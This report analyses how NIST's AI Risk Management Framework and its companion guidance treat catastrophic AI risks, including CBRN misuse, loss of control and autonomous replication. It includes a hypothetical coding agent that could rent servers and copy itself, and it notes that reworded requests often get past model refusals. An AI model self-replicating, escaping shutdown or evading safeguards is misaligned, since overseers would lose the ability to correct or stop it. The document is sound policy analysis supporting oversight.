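# How Government AI Risk Frameworks Treat Catastrophic and Frontier AI Risks

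## Government AI risk frameworks and the extreme risks at issue

A government AI risk framework is a public body's guide to how organizations can identify, assess and treat the risks of the AI systems they build, buy or use. It usually has no legal force. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. Other frameworks serve one industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, wrote one for the examiners who check how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection.

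Government AI risk frameworks mainly address everyday concerns such as bias, privacy and reliability. Some researchers and officials also worry that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or that people could lose the ability to stop an AI system. Whether frameworks designed for everyday concerns can also handle these much larger risks depends partly on how the frameworks work.

### How the AI RMF works

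NIST wrote the AI RMF for organizations of any size in any sector. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the intended users as those who design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, so the same text applies to a hospital choosing diagnostic software and a company training a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time). When NIST launched the framework, it published statements from organizations that had already committed to use or promote it.

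NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the operational part of its risk framework, has four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies, assigns responsibility for AI risk and builds the habits the other functions rely on. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks identified under Map. Under Manage, it ranks those risks, decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and decides whether the project should go ahead.

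The four functions break down into 72 subcategories, each describing a result. Govern 1.6, for example, calls for a way to keep an inventory of the organization's AI systems. Organizations can choose which subcategories to apply and how to achieve them, and a separate Playbook suggests steps. NIST also writes profiles, companion documents that apply the framework to one technology, sector or use. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

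### What "voluntary" means in practice

OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, lists the AI RMF as non-binding, and NIST does not fine organizations for ignoring it. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give organizations the right incentives. Several other bodies have provided some incentives.

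Government purchasing is one way voluntary AI guidance can become binding. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of US federal purchasing, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have required contractors to hand over, on request, existing system documentation consistent with the AI RMF, which NIST only recommends. Industry objected, and in June GSA narrowed the clause to large language models that process government data. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the revision sorted suppliers into four roles aligned with the AI RMF, from the developer of a model to the firm that delivers the finished application. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026)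 reported that GSA issued its policy on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave October 19 as the date it would take effect. The drafts are good evidence of how purchasing can turn advice into an obligation, but what a particular contractor owes depends on the contract.

State legislators have used NIST's work differently, as a legal defense for companies. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bars several uses of AI, including developing systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and sets penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds impossible to cure. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review escapes liability if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. NIST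 can therefore change the terms of the defense by revising its profile, without a vote by the Texas Legislature. A judge may also have to decide what substantial compliance with the profile means, although NIST says the profile's parent framework is not a checklist. Courts elsewhere could treat a widely used framework as evidence of what reasonable care looks like in a negligence case, though this is not a settled rule.

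Legal links of this sort can also be repealed. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to run risk-management programs aligned with the AI RMF or with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to LawFuel. Legislators repealed and re-enacted the law in May 2026, and the AI RMF no longer carries legal weight there. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists duties of notice, documentation and human review instead, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the old law's affirmative defenses were also removed.

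Frameworks also influence later documents more slowly, through their vocabulary. GSA took its supplier roles from NIST, and NIST had adapted its definition of risk from the International Organization for Standardization. People who write contracts, standards and laws save effort by borrowing existing terms. A risk that NIST leaves vague may therefore stay vague in later texts whose authors never considered it.

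### Extreme risks and ordinary failures

An extreme risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or beyond. Some authors use "catastrophic risk" to mean much the same thing.

Ordinary AI failures can be serious, but people can usually notice and repair them. A hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men does real damage, especially if many employers use it. But applicants can complain, auditors can compare selection rates, and an employer can withdraw the tool and compensate the people it turned away. A chatbot that invents a court case misleads the lawyer who trusts it until somebody looks up the citation. The boundary between ordinary and extreme risks is not sharp, because small errors in a widely used system add up. However, the harm from an extreme risk could reach a whole society before anyone corrects it, or could leave nobody able to correct it.

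CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a user is planning an attack, a correct and complete answer might do a great deal of harm while a wrong one may do none, so a developer who tests only for reliability would count the dangerous answer as a success.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The biased hiring tool does not qualify, however bad its rankings are, because the employer can switch it off. Control can be lost to different degrees, but in every case the means of correcting the system have failed.

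Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself and obtains the resources to keep running, such as computing power or money, without human approval. A company running ten thousand copies of a model is not an example, because the company approved them. Either replication or loss of control can occur without the other. Engineers might find and delete every copy of a system that had spread, and people could lose control of a system that never left its original servers, for instance because they depended on it too heavily to turn it off.

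### Severity, probability and intent

NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. The agency prescribes no formula, but many organizations simply multiply the two, and a pair of invented cases shows what that does. Suppose one failure has a 1 in 100 chance each year of harming 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming 100 million:

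0.01 × 10,000 = 100

0.000001 × 100,000,000 = 100

Each risk harms an expected 100 people per year, so a manager who ranks risks by that number would treat them alike. However, a company and its insurers could survive and learn from the smaller disaster, but not the larger one.

An extreme risk is one that would cause very severe harm, whether its probability is high, low or unknown. Two people can agree that an engineered pandemic would be an extreme harm but disagree by a factor of a thousand about how likely AI is to cause one. Much of the argument over frameworks goes wrong when someone mistakes a claim about severity for a claim about probability. NIST separates the two, noting that AI risks can be high- or low-probability and high- or low-impact.

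Harms also differ by intent. NIST's November 2026 announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), distinguishes harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In misuse, the system helps a person who wants the harm, or at least something forbidden, while in an accident nobody wants the harm. Combining intent with severity gives four kinds of case.

| | A person intends harm | Nobody intends harm |
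|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A fraudster has a chatbot write convincing scam emails | A hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly; a chatbot gives a false answer |
| Extreme | An attacker uses AI to help make a biological weapon | People lose the ability to stop a powerful system |

Autonomous replication could result from misuse, if someone releases a self-copying system on purpose, or from unintended behavior, if a system copies itself during a task that nobody meant to include copying. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To counter misuse, a developer can screen users, train the model to refuse, and watch for suspicious requests. These measures don't help when the user is honest but the system does something its operators did not want. To guard against that, developers need tests of the system's own behavior and a shutdown procedure that works.

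### Five levels of coverage

A framework can "cover" a risk in several senses, which the scale below separates. The scale is not taken from any government, and it lets readers compare texts of very different length and purpose on the same terms.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Named | Does the risk appear in the text? |
| Defined | Could two readers agree on what counts as an instance? |
| Assessed | Is there a method for finding out how large the risk is in a given system? |
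| Limited | Is there a stated level of risk, or a stated finding, at which someone must act? |
| Required | Does a law make any of this a duty? |

A text can meet a later level without meeting the earlier ones. For example, legislators can require companies to assess a danger that nobody has defined well. An agency can also define a danger carefully and do nothing further about it. Each level therefore needs a separate judgment, and a text may meet a level only in part.

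Privacy is an easy test case for the AI RMF because NIST clearly took it seriously. The framework names the risk by listing "privacy-enhanced" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its chapter on trustworthiness also defines privacy as the norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. This definition is broad, but readers can base arguments on it.

NIST's framework only partly covers assessment. Under Map 1.6, people who work on a system gather its requirements, and NIST gives the example that the system "shall respect the privacy of its users." Under Measure 2.10, they examine and document the privacy risk that they mapped. Measure 2.10 instructs them to assess the risk but provides no method, because it contains no test, metric or description of what a sufficient examination would include.

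NIST sets no amount of leaked personal data, and no test result, at which a developer must hold back a release. The omission is deliberate, as NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance," meaning the amount of risk an organization is willing to bear to achieve its goals. Even for safety, the organization sets its own tolerance, which the remaining risk must not exceed under Measure 2.6.

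Nor does the AI RMF create a legal duty. Govern 1.1 points readers to whatever laws already apply, and for privacy there are plenty. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, is one source of duties. Under it, federal agencies must have policies and contract terms that secure compliance with privacy law whenever they buy an AI system that will handle personal information. (The memorandum does not reach AI that agencies acquire as part of national security systems.)

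For privacy, one of the most familiar concerns in the field, the AI RMF clearly meets two of the five criteria, partly meets one and fails two. The same result for an extreme risk would not by itself prove that NIST had neglected it. The difference would lie outside the framework, because legislators and regulators had set binding rules on privacy long before NIST wrote about AI. A voluntary framework can be less strict where others have already set limits.

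### Counting mentions

Counting how often each framework uses "catastrophic," "biological" or "loss of control" would overstate how fully some frameworks address extreme risks and understate it for others, although it would be a quicker way to compare them.

Keyword counts miss provisions that bear on a risk without naming it. Under Manage 2.4 of the AI RMF, organizations keep mechanisms in place, and assign people, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. This provision bears on loss of control, but a search for "loss of control" would not find it. Counts also give a word in a list of examples the same weight as a word in an instruction. The AI RMF's reference to catastrophic risks, for example, is in a passage on when to halt development, where a single sentence could matter more than a page of examples.

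On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and "AI" with "SI." Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, and the word comes up mostly in discussions of extreme risk. The bank examiners' 2026 framework uses it in connection with customer service and credit decisions. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that the agency edited the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. A researcher who counted "super intelligence" in US documents from before and after that week would mistake the change in terminology for a sudden increase in official concern about systems that surpass humans.

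## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about catastrophic risk

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) addresses catastrophic risk most directly in one sentence (section 1.2.3 of the PDF and 1.1.3 of the online edition). NIST writes that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels," until the risks become manageable. Its examples of such cases are when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present."

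On its face, this is a strong instruction. It applies to development as well as deployment, so a company might have to stop training a model that nobody outside the company has used. Catastrophic risk is also the only kind of risk the sentence names, with no mention of bias or privacy. How much the instruction requires in practice depends on who decides whether a catastrophic risk is present, what they look for, and who checks their decision.

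### Who decides, by what test, and who checks

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework leaves decisions about catastrophic risk to the organization. It gives the most urgent priority to risks "which the organization determines to be highest," and it names no one else to judge whether a risk is serious enough to stop development or deployment. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, and Manage 1.1 calls for a determination of whether development or deployment should proceed, but neither gives regulators a role.

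The NIST AI Risk Management Framework does not define "catastrophic" or explain when a catastrophic risk is "present" and development should therefore stop. "Present" must mean something closer to "present to an unacceptable degree," but readers have to work out what degree is unacceptable. If risk combines probability with magnitude, any chance of a terrible outcome is a catastrophic risk, and a literal reading would require a developer to stop work on a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a pandemic. NIST probably did not intend that.

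NIST's sentence on unacceptable risk, which lists catastrophic risks as an example, can be read in two ways. It may mean that catastrophic risks are always unacceptable, which would set a limit for every organization that uses the framework. Or it may mean that each organization decides which risks it will not accept, and that catastrophic risks will usually be among them. The surrounding text favors this weaker reading, because NIST declines to prescribe risk tolerance in the section immediately before, and a general bar on catastrophic risk would do so. A safety officer could still cite the sentence with some force to argue for a halt, though a chief executive could use the surrounding text to argue against one.

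UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a letter from five researchers, noted that an older NIST guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, already has criteria for rating an impact as a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organizations or society. NIST did not include those criteria in the chapter.

Under Measure 1.3, NIST asks for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors," so a company can meet the subcategory with its own staff. Assessors consult outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance," so a company that tolerates more risk can also consult outsiders less about it. The only person to review a finding of no catastrophic risk could therefore be an employee from another team who reports to the same executives as the developers.

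### When nobody has set a tolerance

NIST says an organization should set its risk tolerance by following whatever limits its laws, sector or profession already provide. Where none exist, it "should define reasonable risk tolerance" itself. Hospitals and airlines have long-established safety rules to draw on, but in January 2023 a company whose model might help someone culture a pathogen had very few, so it largely had to decide for itself what was reasonable.

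NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people have not resolved how to specify a risk tolerance. Extreme risks seem to be the clearest example. A developer could therefore cite NIST's guidance to support either defining a tolerance and proceeding, or concluding that the framework does not fit the problem. NIST does not explain how to choose between these options or what to use instead of the framework.

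In the second draft of the AI RMF, released in August 2022, NIST claimed that the framework "equips organizations to define reasonable risk tolerance." Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade commented on that draft, asking for simple guidance on how to do this. NIST removed the claim from the final version without adding the guidance. In that version, organizations define their risk tolerance before the framework becomes useful.

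*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which regulators would set a threshold for each category of risk and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. US nuclear regulators similarly expect reactor designers to show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years. For both AI-enabled biological weapons and widespread loss of control, the paper suggests a threshold of 1 in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrations, and proving compliance would be very difficult. But all companies would face the same limit, whereas the AI RMF lets each choose its own.

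### Harm and safety

The AI RMF is broad enough to include harms of any size. NIST lists possible harms to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet, and its first figure gives examples under people, organizations and ecosystems. The Federation of American Scientists quoted entries from the figure in the August draft, including harm to an organization's reputation and to a person's civil liberties, rights or physical safety. The figure sorts harms by who or what suffers them and has no scale of severity. A team could use it as a reminder that AI can harm society, but not to tell a serious harm to society from a catastrophic one.

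NIST's definition of "safe" is more useful. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions," lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. (NIST took this wording from an international standard after Amazon Web Services pointed out that the August draft had misquoted it.) Any extreme risk would endanger life, so the definition covers it. An engineer can define the roads and weather in which a self-driving car must be safe. But the dangerous conditions for a general-purpose model are hard to define in advance, because they include clever attackers and behavior the developer never expected.

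The same passage contains the AI RMF's strongest rule on priority, which is that organizations should deal first and most thoroughly with safety risks that could kill or seriously injure someone. Because the rule depends on severity and covers even potential risks, a developer who follows it cannot give an engineered pandemic low priority merely because it seems unlikely. NIST also recommends simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down or intervene when it departs from expected behavior, all of which are relevant to loss of control.

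### Applying the subcategories to an extreme risk

None of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories contains the word "catastrophic" or repeats the instruction to cease. A company that adopts the framework by copying its subcategory tables into a spreadsheet could therefore miss that instruction. Still, a developer worried about biological misuse, for example, can assemble a fairly serious program from the general subcategories.

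A team following the framework first documents possible impacts on society and the planet (Map 1.1). It then estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact from expected use, past uses, incident reports, outside feedback or other data (Map 5.1). Past uses and incident reports will provide little data on harms that have never happened. The team starts measuring with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). It also considers other ways to track risks for which no metric exists (Measure 3.2), so it cannot drop a risk just because it is hard to quantify.

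Measure 2.6 covers safety testing. The organization shows that the system can fail safely, using metrics that include response times when something goes wrong. Measure 2.7 covers testing for security and resilience, and NIST says resilience extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model. A developer could reasonably include tests of whether a model assists with weapons here, although NIST does not mention them.

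Two parts of the framework could let a catastrophic risk be missed or given low priority. Measure 2.6 and 2.7 both apply to risks or properties "as identified in the map function," so a danger nobody thought of at the start may never be tested. Measure 3.1, on tracking unanticipated and emergent risks, is a partial safeguard, but it works largely by monitoring how a system performs once it is in use. Manage 1.2 has organizations rank risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods," so a catastrophic risk could lose priority because it has no known remedy. The instruction to cease, however, calls for a halt when an organization cannot yet manage a risk. A careful developer would let that instruction override the ranking, but NIST does not tell developers to do so.

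### A coding agent that talks only to computers

NIST's advice on priorities matters most for systems that look harmless at first. NIST suggests higher initial priority for systems that are trained on sensitive data, such as personal information, or whose outputs have a "direct or indirect impact on humans." Systems "designed to interact only with computational systems" and trained on non-sensitive data "may call for lower initial prioritization." NIST says organizations should still assess these lower-priority systems regularly because they "can have downstream safety or social implications."

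Suppose a software company builds a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own. The agent receives bug reports from another program, and no human ever types a message to it. It writes fixes, rents cloud servers to test them, and installs the successful ones on customers' computers, including those of a water utility. The agent learned from technical manuals and from source code that the company had stripped of personal details.

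A careless reader of the framework checks whom the agent talks to and what data it learned from, and gives it a low priority. The review team spends the month on a customer-service chatbot instead. The team does record the agent's purpose under Map 1.1 and show under Measure 2.5 that the agent's fixes work. But nobody wrote down a safety risk during mapping, so the team finds nothing to evaluate under Measure 2.6. The agent is deployed with permission to rent servers and install software, and nobody has tested its shutdown procedure.

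A conscientious reader notices the words "initial" and "indirect." People drink the utility's water, so the agent's outputs affect humans indirectly, and by NIST's criterion it belongs in the higher-priority group. She also asks what the agent's permissions allow. It can rent servers and install programs on them, which is most of what a system would need to copy itself. She lists self-copying as an impact under Map 5.1, has another team test for it under Measure 2.6, monitors server rentals under Measure 2.4, and rehearses cutting off the agent's credentials under Manage 2.4. She also sets her own risk tolerance, under which the company will not deploy the agent if it ever starts an unrequested copy of itself in a test.

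Both readers could truthfully report that they had used the AI RMF. The careless reader skipped a sentence about reassessing the system later, but that sentence did not explain what to look for. NIST's example of non-sensitive data, "data collected from the physical environment," suggests industrial sensors more than programming agents, which few companies ran when the framework came out. The passage also says only that these systems "may" call for lower priority. Still, whom a system interacts with and what data it was trained on are useful for spotting privacy and bias problems but are poor indicators of what it can do. Its abilities and permissions matter much more for an extreme risk.

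### How the sentence changed

NIST reduced what it said about catastrophic risk as it developed the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) described effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as a challenge particular to AI. For scenarios involving "catastrophic risks to society," it recommended attention to the combined risk from many unlikely but severe effects and to the alignment of advanced systems, meaning the match between what they do and what people intend. By August 2022, NIST had replaced its description of one dangerous combination with a list of ways in which risks vary, saying that AI's effects could be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, and so on.

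The initial draft of March 2022 did not mention catastrophic risk. It had a section on thresholds, which NIST defined as values that "trigger a response, action, or escalation," but NIST did not prescribe any in this draft either. Where a system posed unacceptable risks, the draft raised the question of "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all." This was stronger than the final text in one respect, because it allowed for never building a system, while the later sentence describes a pause. The draft also called for evaluating whether benefits outweighed risks, ideally by an independent third party or by experts who had not built the system.

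Two publications in June 2022 called for more attention to catastrophic risks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) recommended that the framework cover such risks, and *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, by Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), provided supplementary guidance on them. NIST added the "cease" sentence in its next draft, in August. Such requests plausibly had an effect, though NIST gave no reason for the addition in the draft. The Berkeley researchers asked NIST to keep the sentence, and it did, with several changes.

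| | August 2022 draft | January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "In some cases" | "In cases" |
| Trigger | "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Imminent harm | "negative impacts" | "significant negative impacts" |
| Catastrophic harm | "catastrophic risks are present" | No change |
| Work can resume once risks are | "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" |
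| Section | Risk tolerance | Risk prioritization |

Dropping "some" made the instruction firmer. The effect of changing "highest" to "unacceptable" is harder to judge. "Highest" was vague and could have covered a company's riskiest product even if that product was fairly safe. But it did not depend on how much risk the company was willing to accept, as "unacceptable" does on the weaker reading.

The change from "mitigated" to "managed" may be the most important one. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but under Manage 1.3, managing a risk can also mean transferring or accepting it, and NIST makes no exception for catastrophic risks. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by formally accepting it, and that it could resume work. The August wording would not have allowed this argument. A critic could reply that accepting such a risk is not managing it "sufficiently,"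 and NIST may simply have wanted a word that matched the name of its fourth function.

The final version also added risk tolerance to the safety subcategory. The August draft required an organization to demonstrate that its deployed product was safe. The final version requires it to do so before deployment, as the Berkeley researchers had requested, and to show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance." This is more realistic, since no product is perfectly safe, but it lets the organization set part of the standard it must meet.

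Neither draft's chapter on risk contains the passage on systems that interact only with computers. NIST had collected written comments on both drafts and discussed them at workshops, but reviewers had not seen this wording, so they could not object to it with an example like the coding agent.

### Grading the AI RMF

The grades below apply the five levels of coverage to version 1.0 alone, without the profiles that NIST wrote later.

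| Risk | Named | Defined | Assessed | Limited | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in general | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| CBRN misuse | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Autonomous replication | No | No | No | Partly | No |

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework mentions catastrophic risk as a general category but names none of the three specific dangers. It comes closest to autonomous replication when it lists the "exfiltration of models" among common security concerns, but this refers to theft through a system's access points, not to a model copying itself. Without definitions, readers could easily disagree about whether a given finding counts.

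The grades for assessment are generous. As with privacy earlier, a risk gets partial credit if the framework says to assess it, even without giving a method. Catastrophic risk in general qualifies because Map 5.1 calls for estimates of likelihood and magnitude. CBRN misuse qualifies because the framework includes misuse under resilience, and loss of control qualifies because Measure 2.6 covers safe failure and response times. Autonomous replication gets no credit because it is covered only by a general instruction to track emergent risks, which is too loosely related to count.

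All four rows get partial credit for a limit because the "cease" sentence covers any danger that a reader accepts as catastrophic. Privacy received no credit at that level. NIST did not define "catastrophic," so an organization can avoid the halt by disputing that the word applies. The AI RMF imposes no legal duties, so the last column is the same in every row.

### The revision under way

NIST originally expected to formally review the framework, with public input, no later than 2028, but it is already revising the text. A notice on NIST's online edition reads "A revised version is in progress" and mentions a July 2025 White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing those references would not require changing the "cease" sentence, although NIST could change it anyway.

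NIST's main page for the framework, which includes news from April 2026, lists no release date for the revised version and still offers version 1.0 for download. Version 1.0, which contains the sentence on catastrophic risk, is the latest known version. NIST would number a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so the new version's number will show how large NIST considers the changes.

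## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

NIST did not mention weapons in the 2023 AI RMF, but it has since written more about CBRN misuse than about loss of control or autonomous replication. CBRN misuse fits a risk framework more easily. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, and governments already restrict exports of sensitive materials and oversee research on dangerous pathogens, so NIST did not have to persuade anyone that the outcome is unacceptable. Misuse also involves an adversary, so an analyst can describe a person or group and ask what they lack and whether a model would supply it.

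Government agencies have also studied these weapons for decades, whereas none has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control. NIST's draft guide for model developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), proposes that developers test what a model can do and that agencies tell them which attackers and scenarios to worry about. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described a task force on AI and national security, chaired by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that includes the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

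### Uplift and how evaluators measure it

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success at a task compared with other tools, such as a search engine. If a novice succeeds 1 percent of the time with a search engine and 4 percent with a model, the uplift is a factor of 4, or 3 percentage points. A ratio can mislead when reported without the starting rate, because a rise from 20 to 80 percent is also a factor of 4 but is 60 percentage points.

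Building a weapon takes a chain of tasks, and uplift on one of them may matter little. Suppose a project has three independent steps, at which a novice succeeds 50, 50 and 1 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025

In this invented example, a model that made the first step certain would only double the chance of overall success, from 0.25 percent to 0.5 percent. A model that raised the chance of completing the third step from 1 percent to 50 percent would multiply the overall chance by 50, to 12.5 percent. Evaluators therefore need to know which step stops most people, and they depend on specialists to identify it.

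Automated tests, which put hundreds or thousands of questions to a model, take the fewest resources to run. NIST recommends them mainly for ruling out danger, since a model that fails easy questions probably can't help with hard ones. But NIST notes that the best models often match human experts on the simpler tasks, so these tests can do little to rule out danger in those models. In an expert test, specialists question the model and judge whether its answers are accurate and would be useful to someone with bad intentions. Their judgment is partly subjective, and an answer that impresses a virologist might be useless to a beginner who can't follow it.

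In an uplift study, researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, set both the same tasks, and compare the results. NIST's draft recommends that participants have roughly the skills of the attacker in question, enough time to finish, and a chance to get used to the model. It also advises researchers to look closely at the best performers as well as the average, because one unusually able participant may represent a significant risk. For safety, researchers can replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones that demand similar skills.

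Safeguard checks test whether an attacker could use the capabilities that those methods measure. A team of testers, called a red team, tries to defeat the model's refusals and filters. NIST wants the team to know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and suggests making the team's task easier if it has less time or money than a real attacker. NIST calls current safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle," because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it.

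### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a companion to the AI RMF that shares its main title. It lists twelve risks alphabetically, starting with "CBRN Information or Capabilities." NIST defines this risk as easier access to, or synthesis of, "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. "Materially nefarious" is imprecise, but readers can tell what kind of finding would count, which they could not do with "catastrophic" in the AI RMF.

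NIST hedged the entry heavily. The entry begins "In the future, GAI [generative AI] may enable" and cites recent studies in which models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries." NIST inferred that those models did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It added that making a chemical or biological agent would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure. It also warned that specialized design tools trained on chemical or biological data might go beyond what a chatbot could offer.

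These hedges were reasonable in July 2024, but they seem somewhat inconsistent with the profile's introduction, where NIST says it leaves out speculative risks from "more advanced, future GAI systems." NIST included CBRN misuse even though it described the risk as largely a future problem.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases in the company's account. The cases don't prove that a weapons program existed or establish how much Claude helped. But a developer already has to make decisions about suspicious users, which the profile's wording treats as a future problem. The users were also scientists, whereas NIST had singled out people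 "without formal scientific training" as those a model might help most.

NIST tagged 31 of the profile's 212 suggested actions as relevant to CBRN risk. It tagged more than twice as many for information integrity, which concerns false and misleading content. Most of the 31, such as getting outside evaluations or protecting whistleblowers, would suit many risks. Only seven mention CBRN in the instruction itself, and an eighth refers to "weapons creation."

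A developer could still build a useful program from them. Before developing a highly capable model, it would write a test plan and a policy for responding to the results (GV-1.3-003). It would review training data for CBRN information and remove some where appropriate (MG-3.1-004), involve national security professionals (GV-2.1-004), and regularly test whether users could get around the safeguards (MS-2.6-007). It would also set minimum thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment (GV-1.3-002) and plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk became unacceptable (GV-1.3-007).

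The last two come closest to setting a limit. NIST tells organizations to have thresholds but suggests no values for them. The same action also covers confabulation (false statements that a model presents with confidence), although a threshold for invented citations has little in common with one for help with a biological weapon.

NIST also reworked the "cease" sentence from the AI RMF. The AI RMF's third example of unacceptable risk is that "catastrophic risks are present," while the profile's is that "large-scale risks could occur." The profile's condition is much easier to meet, but the consequence is weaker, because NIST asks the organization to reevaluate its risk tolerances (GV-1.3-006) and leaves halting to the separate plan. The AI RMF let a company manage a catastrophic risk by accepting it, and another action in the profile partly fixes this. For risks above the organization's tolerance,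 the action lists mitigating, transferring or avoiding them, but not accepting them (MG-1.3-001). NIST tagged it only for information security, though, so someone who filters the tables for CBRN would not find it.

### What AI 800-1 adds

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, wrote AI 800-1 for developers of "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out in July 2024, and the second in January 2025. The guidance covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents.

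Under NIST's second draft, a developer's first step is to write threat profiles before training. Each profile identifies an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks a model could help with, and the resulting harm. The profiles are a large improvement on the AI RMF's general instruction to estimate likelihood and magnitude, because they break an unprecedented event into parts that people can study separately.

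An appendix applies the method to chemical and biological misuse. It describes sample attackers, from an organized violent group to a lone person with little expertise, and sorts their obstacles into technical, operational and motivational ones. A model might remove a technical obstacle by explaining a procedure, but it can't provide a laboratory. It could also weaken a motivational obstacle by making a daunting project look manageable, an effect that a test of factual knowledge would miss. The developer then ranks scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the attacker could already do, and how likely the model is to get the attacker past the obstacles.

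NIST similarly matches safeguards to capabilities. For capabilities with many legitimate uses, such as summarizing scientific literature, a developer might only verify users' identities and monitor them. For capabilities that have significant legitimate uses but could also cause serious harm, it might also confirm that a user works at a real institution. For capabilities with almost no legitimate use, it might restrict access very tightly. This approach is more usable than a general instruction to refuse dangerous requests, which would also obstruct medical research.

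The draft is less definite about what a developer should do when it can't adequately manage the risk. The developer should then "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed" (Practice 5.3). NIST recommends a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the developer will accept, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain harms, but the developer measures adequacy against its own risk tolerance. The firmest instruction concerns theft. When a developer relies on keeping a model confidential and learns that the risk of unauthorized access has increased, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it judges that risk to be under control.

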